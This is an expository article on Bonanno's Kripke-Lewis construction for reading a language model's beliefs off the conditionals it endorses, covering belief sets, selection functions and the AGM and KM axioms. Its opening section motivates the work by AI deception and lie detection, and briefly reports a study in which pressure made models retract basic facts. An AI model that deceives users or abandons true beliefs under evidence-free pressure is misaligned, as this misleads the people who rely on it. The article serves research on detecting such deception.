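# Inferring a language model's beliefs from the conditionals it endorses: the Kripke-Lewis construction and its conditions

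## Why look to conditionals for what a language model believes?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. If someone asks a current model whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, it answers yes, and most people would find it natural to say that the model believes this. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "believes" is the right word. But logic has a method for working out what an agent believes from the "if" sentences it accepts, and a language model will answer as many "if" questions as it is asked. Bonanno (2024) made the method precise in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*. The agents in Bonanno's theory are idealised reasoners, and it is an open question whether the method would give a language model a definite set of beliefs.

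People who work on AI safety need some idea of what a model believes to tell whether a false answer is a lie, because lying means saying what one believes to be false. A model that tells a customer there are seats left on a full train may be lying, but it may also be misinformed, or the prompt may have led it to play a role. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that the same is true of deception in general, which requires knowingly misleading someone. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), even whether a model deceived strategically or by reflex depends on what it believed.

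A model's answer to a single direct question is weak evidence of what it believes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) started conversations in which models rejected a plainly false statement and endorsed the basic fact it contradicted. They then pressured the models without offering any evidence on the point itself, and found ways to make them retract the fact or suspend judgement, although some newer models held out longer. The first replies alone would have suggested firm beliefs. The researchers were looking for ways to make models give in, so their result doesn't show how often models would do so in ordinary conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, and adds that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction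 to play a role.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms: as a probability above which to act, as the penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often required more confidence before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest model they examined in this way showed little of this effect, and for the best models a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the other answers together. So one well-chosen question may be nearly enough to learn a good model's confidence in a single event. But the answer doesn't show how that belief relates to the model's other beliefs. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80%, we still don't know what it thinks will happen to the cricket match if it rains,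 or if it stays dry.

### Belief sets and possible states

Logicians write K for an agent's belief set, the sentences the agent believes. A commuter's K might contain "it is raining" and "the bus leaves at eight". K may also leave out both a sentence and its negation, as when the commuter has no view about whether the bus will be full. The letters φ and ψ (phi and psi) stand for any sentences.

Bonanno assumes that K is consistent and deductively closed. Consistent means that its sentences do not contradict one another, so K cannot contain both "the shop is open all day" and "the shop is shut at noon". Deductively closed means that K contains everything that follows logically from its sentences, so if it contains "Ann or Ben has the key" and "Ann does not have the key", it also contains "Ben has the key". Closure is an idealization, because no person draws every consequence of what they believe.

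The method depends on a second way to picture beliefs, which uses possible states. A possible state is one complete way that the matters in question might stand. Bonanno's example is a person outside two closed rooms who believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. Each light may be on or off, so there are four possible states, and this person considers two of them possible. A person believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every state they consider possible. This person therefore believes that the two lights match, but has no belief about whether the light in Room A is on.

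Beliefs that come from states in this way are automatically closed under logical consequence, because anything that follows from sentences true in every state the agent considers possible is also true in all those states. They are also consistent as long as the agent considers at least one state possible, because no contradiction is true in any state.

### Why the "if" of the logic textbook will not do

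A conditional is a sentence of the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ is the antecedent and ψ is the consequent. The simplest version in logic is the material conditional, written φ → ψ, which means only "either not φ, or ψ". It is false only when φ is true and ψ is false, so "If the kettle is on, the bus is late" counts as true whenever the kettle is off.

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, illustrated the trouble with the material reading using an item from an imagined true-or-false opinion survey, "if China enters the Vietnam War, the United States will use nuclear weapons." On that reading, someone who firmly believes that China will stay out would have to tick "true" for that reason alone, and nobody reasons like this. *The Logic of Conditionals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an older odd example from the logician Hugh MacColl. Whoever John is, at least one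 of "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" and "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" must be true as a material conditional.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read beliefs off conditionals. If an agent believes not-φ, then by closure K contains "either not φ, or ψ" for every sentence ψ, and so contains φ → ψ for every ψ. The consequents of these conditionals include every sentence and its negation. A person who believes that the shop is shut would therefore believe, on the supposition that it is open, both that it has bread and that it has none.

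The material conditional causes trouble only for suppositions that the agent rejects. Where K leaves φ open, the consequents of the material conditionals in K with antecedent φ are exactly what follows from K together with φ, which is a sensible set. But many interesting questions for a language model concern things it takes to be false, so the method needs another conditional. Logicians write it φ > ψ, and it covers both "if φ is so, ψ is so" and "if φ were so, ψ would be so".

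The conditional φ > ψ can hold even if φ does not bring ψ about. Stalnaker gives the example of someone who thinks the United States is bound to use nuclear weapons in the war whatever China does. That person will accept "If China enters the war, the United States will use nuclear weapons" while seeing no connection between the two events. Supposing φ leaves many beliefs unchanged, and those beliefs belong among the consequents as much as anything φ would cause.

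### From a footnote to the closest world

The alternative began as a footnote in Frank Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript that R. B. Braithwaite edited for publication after Ramsey died in 1930. Ramsey considered two people who argue about whether q will be true if p is, when both are unsure about p. He wrote that they add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and argue about q on that basis (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, a person judges a conditional by pretending to believe its antecedent and seeing what else they would then believe.

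Ramsey restricted this to people who are in doubt. He added in the footnote that for someone who is certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses. Sisti argues in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* that later writers neglected this last part, and that it outlines an account of counterfactuals, the conditionals about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. On Sisti's reading, a person who accepts such a conditional is applying a general rule to the antecedent and some unstated background facts.

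A person can accept either of two conflicting conditionals, depending on which background facts they hold fixed. In Ramsey's example, a man has a meeting to attend, and the question is whether he would have gone for a walk if there had been no meeting. If he holds fixed that the secretary is careful, he concludes that he would have received no notice and, since he likes exercise, would have gone for a walk. If he instead holds fixed that he received a notice, he concludes that he would have set off for the meeting.

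Stalnaker extended Ramsey's suggestion to conditionals whose antecedents one believes to be false. On his procedure, one hypothetically adds the antecedent to one's beliefs, adjusts the other beliefs as far as consistency requires while keeping the antecedent fixed, and then considers whether the consequent is true. Stalnaker admitted that there is usually more than one way to make the adjustment, and that logic alone does not determine which to use.

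Stalnaker then moved from beliefs to truth. He treated a possible world, a complete way that everything might be, as the counterpart in reality of a stock of hypothetical beliefs. So φ > ψ is true if ψ is true in the closest world where φ is true, meaning the one that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. A selection function takes a world and an antecedent and returns the closest world where the antecedent is true. If the antecedent is already true in the starting world, the function returns that world.

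Unlike a true material conditional, a true conditional of this kind can become false when a further condition is added to its antecedent. "If this match were struck, it would light" can be true while "if this match had been soaked overnight and were struck, it would light" is false, because the closest world where the match is struck is not one where it was soaked. A questioner who has established what an agent believes on one supposition therefore cannot assume that the results hold for a more detailed one.

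The philosopher David Lewis objected to the assumption that there is always a single closest world where the antecedent is true. His example, from a 1973 paper reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, is a pair of composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. Suppose they had been compatriots. A world where both are French and a world where both are Italian may be equally close to ours. If so, there is no single closest world, and an account that requires one makes any consequent true by default, even that they would have been Ukrainian. Lewis's first repair was to allow ties and count φ > ψ as true when ψ holds in all of the closest worlds where φ is true. It is then true that they would have been both French or both Italian, but not that they would have been both French, or that they would have been both Italian.

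This means that someone who is sure of all the actual facts can still have no view on a question under some supposition. On Stalnaker's version, that person would have to hold a view on every question under every supposition. When France and Italy are tied, an interviewer who forces a choice between them gets an answthat corresponds to no belief.

Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest world. If we suppose that someone of ordinary height is over seven feet tall, then for any height we imagine above seven feet, there is another that is still above seven feet but closer to the person's real height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers are nonetheless willing to assume that a closest world exists. Bonanno's construction makes this assumption too, but follows Lewis in allowing ties, so for any condition that holds in some state, there is at least one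 closest state where it holds, and there may be several.

### Beliefs now and beliefs under a supposition

Informally, the proposal is to collect everything an agent says would hold if φ, and to treat the collection as what the agent believes on the supposition that φ. This suppositional belief set, written K∘φ, is different from K, though the two are easy to confuse.

One of Bonanno's examples shows the difference between K, the set of an agent's beliefs, and the suppositional set. The narrator has a colleague, Louis, who is so shy that he has never come to a department party. The narrator missed yesterday's party and believes that Louis did too. On the supposition that Louis went, the narrator believes that he was anxious and left early. "Louis was at the party" and "Louis left early" are in the suppositional set but not in K, while "Louis is shy" is in both. The narrator already believes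 the conditional that if Louis went to the party, he was anxious and left early. Bonanno's *Supposing versus learning* treats such a conditional as an expression of the agent's current beliefs, in contrast to the change of mind that might follow if somebody reliable reported that Louis had been there.

Whether a model has lied depends on K, the set of its beliefs. If a user asks a model to imagine Louis at the party and it describes him leaving early, it has not asserted anything it disbelieves. Conditionals may still help us infer K because, as Stalnaker observed, supposing something you already believe doesn't require you to change your other beliefs. So for any φ in K, what the agent accepts when supposing φ should be the same as K, and a questioner could use a trivial supposition such as "either it is raining or it is not". This works only if the agent's conditionals fit Stalnaker's observation,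 which one has to check.

With a language model, we have to rely on its answers for all of this. We say that a model endorses a conditional if it answers yes under a stated rule, which fixes how to word the question, how often to ask it and how many yeses are enough. The wording can change what is in the set. Lewis (2013), in *Counterfactuals*, a reissue of the 1973 book, discusses a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams: "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have." A person who thinks that Oswald acted alone will accept the first and probably reject the second, so the set includes "someone else killed Kennedy" if we suppose Oswald's innocence in the first way, but probably not if we suppose it in the second.

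A set is well defined when its definition settles, for each sentence, whether that sentence is in it. A model that endorses ψ at one time and rejects it at another, under the same rule, has no well-defined K. If a model endorses both "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ", the consequents it endorses cannot all be true in any possible state. What conditions must a model's answers meet for it to have a set of beliefs, either now or on the supposition that φ?

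## How does the Kripke-Lewis construction get beliefs from conditionals?

Bonanno starts from an idealised agent whose conditionals always yield a set of beliefs, then works out which patterns of belief such an agent can have. The agent is represented by a Kripke-Lewis frame, named after Lewis and Saul Kripke, a philosopher whose semantics links each state to the states possible from it. A frame has three parts, written ⟨S, B, f⟩.

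### The parts of a frame

S is a set of states. For the two closed rooms with lights, it has four members, one for each combination of on and off. Any set of states is an event, so the event that the light in Room B is on is the set of states where it is on.

The belief relation B links each state s to the states that the agent considers possible when s is the actual state, and B(s) is the set of those states. Bonanno requires B to be serial, which means that B(s) always has at least one member. B(s) doesn't have to include s itself, so an agent can rule out the actual state and have false beliefs.

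The selection function f takes a state s and an event E that has at least one member, and gives f(s, E), the states in E that are closest to s. It meets three conditions for every such s and E:

- f(s, E) has at least one member.
- Every member of f(s, E) is in E. The closest states where the light is on are states where the light is on.
- If s is in E, then s is in f(s, E). No state is closer to s than s itself.

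Logicians call the last condition weak centring. It is weak because other states may tie with s, whereas Stalnaker's selection function returned only the starting world if the antecedent was already true there. In *Supposing and learning*, Bonanno (2026) leaves all three conditions out of the definition and adds versions of them back as separate properties, to show which axiom depends on which property. The construction is easier to follow with the original definition, which includes all three.

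A valuation connects a frame to sentences by fixing the states where each simple sentence is true. The truth of compound sentences follows in the usual way, so "not φ" (written ¬φ) is true wherever φ is false, and "φ and ψ" (written φ ∧ ψ) is true wherever both are true. Logicians call a frame with a valuation a "model", a sense unrelated to language models. The notation ‖φ‖ stands for the set of states where φ is true.

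The rule for what the agent believes at s then becomes:

φ ∈ K if and only if B(s) ⊆ ‖φ‖

The symbol ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

### From closest states to suppositional beliefs

In this notation, Lewis's rule that ψ must hold in all the closest states makes φ > ψ true at s′ when f(s′, ‖φ‖) ⊆ ‖ψ‖. The agent believes the conditional if it is true at every state in B(s), just as with any other sentence. Bonanno puts these two ideas together to define the suppositional belief set:

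ψ ∈ K∘φ if and only if f(s′, ‖φ‖) ⊆ ‖ψ‖ for every s′ in B(s)

To work out K∘φ, we take each state the agent considers possible and find the closest states to it where φ is true. K∘φ contains exactly the sentences that are true in all the states found this way. Because the search starts from the states the agent considers possible and not from the actual state, someone with mistaken beliefs carries the mistakes into their suppositions.

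If φ is true in no state of the frame, there are no closest states, so the definition gives no set K∘φ. This is always the case for contradictions.

K∘φ contains what the agent believes would be the case if φ were, which may differ from what the agent would believe if φ were the case. Someone standing outside the closed rooms accepts that if the light in Room B is on, then it is on. But if it were on, this person would still have no view on whether it was, because the door is shut. Bonanno (2025), in *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision*, distinguishes the two by writing membership of the suppositional set as B(φ > ψ), where B here means "the agent believes that" and applies to the whole conditional.

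The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb suggested another way to read the suppositional set, in which ψ belongs to the set when the agent would believe ψ if it believed φ. Bonanno argues that reading the set as belief in conditionals also works, without arguing that Leitgeb's reading is wrong. For a language model, Bonanno's reading has a practical advantage, because a questioner can ask the model about the conditional directly. On Leitgeb's reading, the questioner would need to know what the model would believe if its beliefs were different.

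### Why both sets are consistent and closed

K and K∘φ each contain the sentences that are true at every state in a collection X, which is B(s) for K and the pool for K∘φ. Bonanno proves consistency and closure separately for K and K∘φ, but one argument covers both.

The set is deductively closed because any sentence that follows from sentences true throughout X is also true throughout X.

The set is also consistent if X has at least one member. An inconsistent closed set would contain every sentence, including "p and not p". But that sentence is false at every member of X, so it is not in the set.

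We still need to check that X has a member. B(s) is non-empty because B is serial. The pool is non-empty because B(s) contains at least one state and, starting from that state, f selects at least one state. This argument uses neither weak centring nor the condition that f(s, E) lies inside E.

The proof is about frames and gives no reason to think that any person or language model has consistent beliefs. Consistency comes from the decision to represent beliefs as sentences true throughout a collection of states. If a language model endorses both "if the light in Room B is on, the light in Room A is on" and "if the light in Room B is on, the light in Room A is off", no frame represents its answers, because no state could be in the pool. The same is true if a model endorses "if the light in Room B is on, the lights match" but declines to endorse "if the light in Room B is on, the light in Room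 A is on". Room B's light is on throughout the pool, so if the lights also match there, Room A's light must be on too.

### The two rooms in full

Let a mean that the light in Room A is on, and b that the light in Room B is on. The four states are:

| State | Room A | Room B | Does the observer consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | on | off | no |
| s2 | on | on | yes |
| s3 | off | off | yes |
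| s4 | off | on | no |

The observer believes that the lights match, written a ↔ b, so B(s) is {s2, s3} for every state s. Bonanno takes the actual state to be s1, which makes the belief false. K contains a ↔ b and everything that follows from it, but not a, b, ¬a or ¬b.

Bonanno then tells two stories. In both, a motion sensor turns on the light in a room when something enters, and the light stays on until someone switches it off by hand. In the first, the observer is certain that nobody has entered either room, and sees a snapshot showing that the light in Room B is on. The observer concludes that both lights are on, since they match. In the second, the observer sees a robot enter Room B. The robot can't switch lights off, so the observer concludes that the light in Room B is now on. But it may have been off a moment ago, so the observer has no view about the light in Room A.

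The snapshot story is an example of belief revision, and the robot story is an example of belief update. According to *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026), update is for information that the world has changed, while revision is for information that an earlier description of an unchanged world was mistaken. The standard axioms for revision, called AGM, come from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Those for update, called KM, come from Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon. Logicians write the suppositional set as K∗φ under the AGM axioms and as K⋄φ under the KM axioms. Although both stories are about new information, Bonanno shows that the same frames can represent what someone merely supposes.

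The two stories have the same states and the same B, and differ only in f. A full selection function for four states has 60 values, one for each state combined with each of the 15 non-empty events. Bonanno gives only the values needed for supposing b, but two simple rules agree with those values and supply the rest.

The fewest-changes rule selects the states we can reach by switching the fewest lights. Suppose b. In s2, b is already true, so the rule selects s2. From s3, where both lights are off, we can make b true by switching one light, which takes us to s4, or both lights, which takes us to s2, so the rule selects s4. The pool is {s2, s4}, and b is true in both states but a is true only in s2. So K⋄b contains b and whatever follows from it, but not a. The observer believes "if b, then b" but does not believe "if b, then a and b", which matches the robot story.

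The belief-first rule gives priority to states that the observer already considers possible. If the condition is true in s2 or s3, the rule selects whichever of them it is true in, and otherwise it selects every state where the condition is true. Suppose b again. Of s2 and s3, only s2 has the light on in Room B, so the rule selects s2 from both starting points. The pool is just {s2}, and K∗b contains a ∧ b. The observer now believes "if b, then a and b", as in the snapshot story. (This rule applies to searches that start from s2 or s3. From s1 and s4, where the observer's suppositions never start, the fewest-changes rule will do.)

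The rules give these pools for some other suppositions:

| Supposition | Pool under fewest changes | Pool under belief-first |
|---|---|---|
| The light in Room B is on | s2, s4 | s2 |
| The light in Room B is off | s1, s3 | s3 |
| Exactly one light is on | s1, s4 | s1, s4 |
| The lights match | s2, s3 | s2, s3 |

The two rules differ on the first two suppositions, which the observer has no view about, and agree on the others. When the observer supposes that exactly one light is on, they must give up the belief that the lights match. Both rules then leave s1 and s4 tied, so the observer believes that exactly one light is on but has no view about which.

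Under the belief-first rule, closeness depends partly on what the observer believes, not only on how much the states resemble each other. This is why s2 is closer to s3 than s4 is, even though s2 differs from s3 in both lights and s4 differs in only one. Bonanno calls this principle "doxastic priority" (doxastic means "to do with belief") and compares it to a proposal by Stalnaker for conditionals like "if the light is on, ...". Stalnaker suggested that if people in a conversation are treating certain worlds as live possibilities, the closest world should be one of these wherever possible.

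### Getting back to present beliefs

Someone who only has an agent's conditionals can recover K from them, but each way of doing this needs some assumptions.

One way is to suppose something trivially true, written ⊤. Since ⊤ is true in every state, weak centring makes each state in B(s) one of its own closest states. The pool therefore contains all of B(s), and anything true throughout the pool is true throughout B(s). So K∘⊤ ⊆ K in every frame.

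But K∘⊤ may leave out some of the agent's beliefs. Weak centring allows ties, so f could select s1 as well as s2 when it starts from s2, even when the condition is ⊤. The lights don't match in s1, so K∘⊤ would lack a ↔ b, which the observer believes. Bonanno rules this out with a KM axiom under which supposing something one already believes changes nothing (if φ is in K, then K∘φ = K). The corresponding property of frames is that if φ is true throughout B(s), f selects only states in B(s) when it starts from a state in B(s). The pool for ⊤ is then exactly B(s), so K∘⊤ = K. The AGM axioms also imply that K∘⊤ = K. Stalnaker's version of the selection function needs no extra assumption, because no other state is tied with a state where the condition holds.

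Laura Giordano and colleagues define belief by this method. In their logic, an agent believes whatever is true in the closest states given ⊤, and there is no separate belief relation. Bonanno objects that their version does not allow false beliefs. It also requires that, for any given condition, all the states the agent considers possible have the same closest states. The robot story does not meet this requirement, because supposing b leads from s2 to s2 but from s3 to s4.

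Any other sentence that the agent already believes can replace ⊤, for the same reason. If the observer supposes that the lights match, the pool is {s2, s3} under both rules, and we get K back. This allows more natural questions than "if it is raining or it is not, is the shop open?", but the questioner must already know one of the agent's beliefs. The questioner can also check whether the agent's answers fit the axiom, because all antecedents that the agent believes should lead to the same set. If a language model believes both that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Italy, but accepts different consequents when supposing each, its answers violate the axiom.

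The last method works with a sentence that the agent has no view about. Ask what the agent believes on the supposition that φ, ask again on the supposition that ¬φ, and keep only what is in both sets. If the AGM axioms hold and neither φ nor ¬φ is in K, this gives exactly K. In symbols, with ∩ for what two sets have in common:

K = (K∗φ) ∩ (K∗¬φ)

The proof uses axioms 3 and 4 of the AGM list. K + φ is everything that follows from K together with φ. By axiom 3, K∗φ ⊆ K + φ, so supposing φ adds only what follows from φ and the agent's existing beliefs. By axiom 4, if ¬φ is not in K, then K ⊆ K∗φ, so an agent who supposes something they have not ruled out keeps all their beliefs.

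First, everything in K is in both suppositional sets. The agent has ruled out neither φ nor ¬φ, so K ⊆ K∗φ and K ⊆ K∗¬φ by axiom 4.

Second, everything in both suppositional sets is in K. Take any ψ in both. By axiom 3, ψ follows from K together with φ, so K contains the material conditional φ → ψ. Similarly, ψ follows from K together with ¬φ, so K contains ¬φ → ψ. Either φ or ¬φ must be true, so ψ follows from these two conditionals. Since K is closed, it contains ψ.

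We can check this on the two rooms. Under the belief-first rule, supposing b gives the sentences true in s2, and supposing ¬b gives the sentences true in s3. The sentences in both sets make up K. K therefore includes the belief that the lights match, which is in both sets, but not a, which is only in the first.

The method fails under the fewest-changes rule. Supposing b gives only what follows from b, and supposing ¬b gives only what follows from ¬b. The two sets share only logical truths, so the belief that the lights match is lost. The fewest-changes rule satisfies all the KM axioms, so those axioms are not enough to recover K in this way. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* describes update as "pointwise" because it updates each possible state separately. The result of updating s3 doesn't depend on whether the observer also considers s2 possible, so it can include states where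 the lights don't match.

Half of the equation still holds, since whatever the agent accepts on both suppositions is in K in any frame where φ and ¬φ are each true somewhere. To see why, suppose ψ is in K∘φ. If φ is true at a state in B(s), weak centring puts that state in the pool, so ψ is true there too. Hence φ → ψ is true throughout B(s), and the argument from the two material conditionals works as before. A questioner who doesn't know whether an agent follows the revision or the update axioms can therefore attribute to it anything it accepts on both suppositions. This method may miss some of the agent's beliefs, even under the AGM axioms if the agent already has a view about φ. For example, when the observer supposes first that exactly one light is on, and then that this is not so, the two resulting sets share only logical truths.

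Bonanno notes that AGM axioms 3 and 4 together make K∗φ equal to K + φ whenever the agent has not ruled out φ. In that case the agent accepts φ > ψ exactly when they believe the material conditional φ → ψ, so the two conditionals can differ only when the agent believes φ is false. Under update, they can also differ when the agent has not ruled out φ. In the robot story, for example, the observer believes b → a but does not accept b > a.

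### What the frames can represent

Bonanno proves two representation theorems, one for update and one for revision, which link frames to the axioms in both directions. An update frame is a frame whose B and f have additional properties matching the KM axioms, and a revision frame has properties matching the AGM axioms. (The original definition of a revision frame omits the property that matches AGM axiom 7, although the proof uses it. Bonanno includes it in a restatement of the theorem in 2025.)

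Proposition 7 is the theorem for update. Any update frame with a valuation and a chosen state s gives a set K and a set K∘φ for every φ that is true somewhere in the frame, and we can extend this partial function to a full one that satisfies the KM axioms. Conversely, if K is consistent and closed, and a function that satisfies the KM axioms assigns a set K⋄φ to every sentence φ, then there is an update frame, with a valuation and a state, where the agent's present beliefs are K and K∘φ = K⋄φ for every consistent φ.

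Proposition 11 is the corresponding theorem for revision. Any revision frame with a valuation and a state gives suppositional sets that we can extend to a full function satisfying the AGM axioms. Conversely, for any consistent, closed K with a function that satisfies the AGM axioms, some revision frame yields the same K and the same K∗φ for every consistent φ.

The partial function has to be extended to cover sentences that are true at no state in the frame. Suppose we delete s1 and s4 from the rooms example, which doesn't change the observer's beliefs. No remaining state has exactly one light on, so the definition gives no suppositional set for "exactly one light is on", even though the sentence is consistent. But the AGM and KM axioms are about functions that assign a set to every sentence. Extending the partial function means adding the missing sets, without changing the existing ones,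 so that the axioms hold for all sentences.

Bonanno extends the function in the simplest possible way. If φ is true nowhere in the frame, the extended function gives only the logical consequences of φ, which include every sentence when φ is a contradiction. Bonanno notes that the aim is to show that some extension exists, not to find the most natural one. Suppose the observer also believes that the building has electricity. In the frame without s1 and s4, the extended function drops this belief on the supposition that exactly one light is on, although a real observer would surely keep it. So we can't use the extension to predict how an agent would answer questions that the frame leaves out.

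To prove that every function has a frame, we let each state be a consistent description that settles every sentence of the language. B(s) contains the descriptions where everything in K is true, and f selects the descriptions where everything in K∗φ is true (or K⋄φ, for update). With only the sentences a and b and their compounds, there are four descriptions, which are the four states of the rooms. If we start from the answers in the snapshot story, the proof gives an f that selects s2 on the supposition that b, as the belief-first rule does.

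This means that f need not correspond to any measure of similarity that the agent uses. The proof defines the "closest" states from the suppositional beliefs themselves. To show that a frame can represent a language model's answers, it would therefore be enough to show that the answers come from a function that satisfies the axioms, without finding a ranking of possible states inside the model.

Bonanno keeps conditionals out of K and K∗φ, which contain only sentences built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "or". The agent's belief in φ > ψ appears in the frame but not in K. This avoids a result that Gärdenfors proved in 1986. If K can contain conditionals, and φ > ψ is in K exactly when ψ is in K∗φ, then only trivial cases of revision satisfy the AGM axioms.

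The two theorems overlap because a frame that has all the properties for revision also has those for update. In *The logic of KM belief update ...*, Bonanno (2026) proves that when the axioms are translated into a logic with symbols for belief and for conditionals, every update axiom is a theorem of the logic of revision. So if an agent's conditionals violate one of those update axioms, they also violate at least one revision axiom.

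## Which consistency and closure conditions must the conditionals satisfy?

A Kripke-Lewis frame can represent an agent's suppositional beliefs if those beliefs satisfy the AGM axioms for revision or the KM axioms for update. These axioms are about whole belief sets, which contain infinitely many sentences, so nobody could check them directly against a language model's answers. Bonanno translated each AGM axiom into a condition on a few conditionals. The translation replaces "ψ is in K∗φ" with "the agent believes φ > ψ", written B(φ > ψ), so a questioner can ask the model about each conditional separately.

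The conditions restrict how an agent's suppositional beliefs fit together but leave much of their content open. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example about someone who believes that John comes from Portugal, that Pedro comes from Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. These beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If this person supposes that Massaguassú is in Brazil, they must give up at least one of the three beliefs, but the axioms don't determine which.

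### The axioms for revision

The table below gives each AGM axiom in three forms. B(s) is still the set of states that the agent considers possible at s, while B in front of a sentence means "the agent believes that". The symbol □ means "true in every state of the frame", so ¬□¬φ means that φ is true in at least one state. For any event E, pool(E) is the set of states that f selects on condition E, starting from the states in B(s), and ∅ is the empty set. The frame properties must hold for every state s and all non-empty events E and F.

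| AGM axiom | Belief sets | Believed conditionals | Frame property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K∗φ is deductively closed | (B(φ > ψ) ∧ B(φ > (ψ → χ))) → B(φ > χ) | none needed |
| 2 | φ ∈ K∗φ | B(φ > φ) | pool(E) ⊆ E |
| 3 | K∗φ ⊆ K + φ | (¬□¬φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → B(φ → ψ) | B(s) ∩ E ⊆ pool(E) |
| 4 | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K∗φ | (¬B¬φ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → B(φ > ψ) | If B(s) ∩ E ≠ ∅, then pool(E) ⊆ B(s) ∩ E |
| 5a | If φ is a contradiction, K∗φ contains every sentence | Rule: if ¬φ is a logical truth, then B(φ > ψ) | none needed |
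| 5b | If φ is not a contradiction, K∗φ leaves some sentence out | (¬□¬φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → ¬B(φ > ¬ψ) | pool(E) ≠ ∅ |
| 6 | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K∗φ = K∗ψ | Rule: if φ ↔ ψ is a logical truth, then B(φ > χ) ↔ B(ψ > χ) | none needed |
| 7 | K∗(φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ) + ψ | (B((φ ∧ ψ) > χ) ∧ ¬□¬(φ ∧ ψ)) → B(φ > (ψ → χ)) | If E ∩ F ≠ ∅, then pool(E) ∩ F ⊆ pool(E ∩ F) |
| 8 | (K∗φ) + ψ ⊆ K∗(φ ∧ ψ), unless ¬ψ ∈ K∗φ | (B(φ > (ψ → χ)) ∧ ¬B(φ > ¬ψ)) → B((φ ∧ ψ) > (ψ ∧ χ)) | If pool(E) ∩ F ≠ ∅, then pool(E ∩ F) ⊆ pool(E) ∩ F |

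An axiom holds under every assignment of truth values to the simple sentences exactly when the frame has the matching property. If the frame lacks the property, Bonanno's proofs show how to find an assignment that breaks the axiom. For axiom 4, we let p be true exactly in E, let q be true exactly in the states that B(s) and E share, and ask whether the agent accepts "if p, then q". In the two-rooms case, if p means that the light in Room B is on, q means that both lights are on. We can therefore distinguish the snapshot story from the robot story by asking, "If the light in Room B is on, are both lights on?"

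For the other axioms, suppose Ann is travelling to a meeting by train. In the next table, "no" means that the model does not endorse the sentence; it may or may not endorse the opposite. "On time" means "not late", and "dry" means "not raining".

| AGM axiom | Plain reading | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent accepts whatever follows from the other things it accepts on the same supposition. | Yes to "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" and "if the train is late, Ann makes the meeting or Ben chairs it"; no to "if the train is late, Ben chairs the meeting" |
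| 2 | On the supposition that φ, the agent accepts φ. | No to "if the train is late, it is late" |
| 3 | An agent that accepts "if φ, then ψ" believes "either not φ, or ψ". | Yes to "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting"; no to "the train is on time or Ann misses the meeting" |
| 4 | An agent that believes "either not φ, or ψ" and has not ruled out φ accepts "if φ, then ψ". | No to "the train is on time"; yes to "the train is on time or Ann misses the meeting"; no to "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" |
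| 5a | On a contradictory supposition, the agent accepts everything. | No to "if the train is both late and not late, Ben chairs the meeting" |
| 5b | On a possible supposition, the agent does not accept both a sentence and its negation. | Yes to "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" and "if the train is late, Ann makes the meeting" |
| 6 | Rewording the supposition without changing its logical content makes no difference. | Yes to "if the train is late and it is raining, Ann misses the meeting"; no to "if it is raining and the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" |
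| 7 | An agent that accepts χ on the supposition of both φ and ψ accepts "either not ψ, or χ" on the supposition of φ alone. | Yes to "if the train is late and it is raining, Ann misses the meeting"; no to "if the train is late, it is dry or Ann misses the meeting" |
| 8 | If the agent supposes φ without rejecting ψ, it keeps what it accepted when it supposes ψ as well. | No to "if the train is late, it is dry"; yes to "if the train is late, it is dry or Ann misses the meeting"; no to "if the train is late and it is raining, Ann misses the meeting" |

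Bonanno suggests the wording "if φ is the case" when the agent considers φ possible, and "if φ were the case" when it believes φ is false. A questioner who switches between them during a test may be asking about a different conditional.

### Violations that rule out every frame

Under Bonanno's original definition of a frame, axioms 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6 hold in every frame wherever K∘φ is defined. If a language model's answers break one of them, no choice of states, beliefs and closeness can represent those answers.

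Axiom 1 holds because K∘φ contains whatever is true in every state of a single set. Axiom 6 holds because f takes a set of states rather than a sentence, and logically equivalent sentences are true in the same states. So no frame fits a model whose answers change when we replace the antecedent with a logically equivalent one, even if each answer is sensible by itself. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor adopt the same requirement for sentences of the form "if φ, normally ψ". They note that, given their other basic rules, it would be enough to require that swapping the two halves of an "and" never changes the answer.

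The remaining axioms in this group come from Bonanno's conditions on f. Axiom 2 holds because every state f selects as closest for φ is one where φ is true. Axiom 3 follows from weak centring, and axiom 5b holds because f always selects at least one state. If we drop these conditions, as Bonanno does in the later papers, only axioms 1 and 6 still hold automatically. We could then represent an agent who rejects "if the train is late, it is late", but only by counting some states where the train is on time among the closest states where it is late, and it is hard to see what "closest" could mean in that case.

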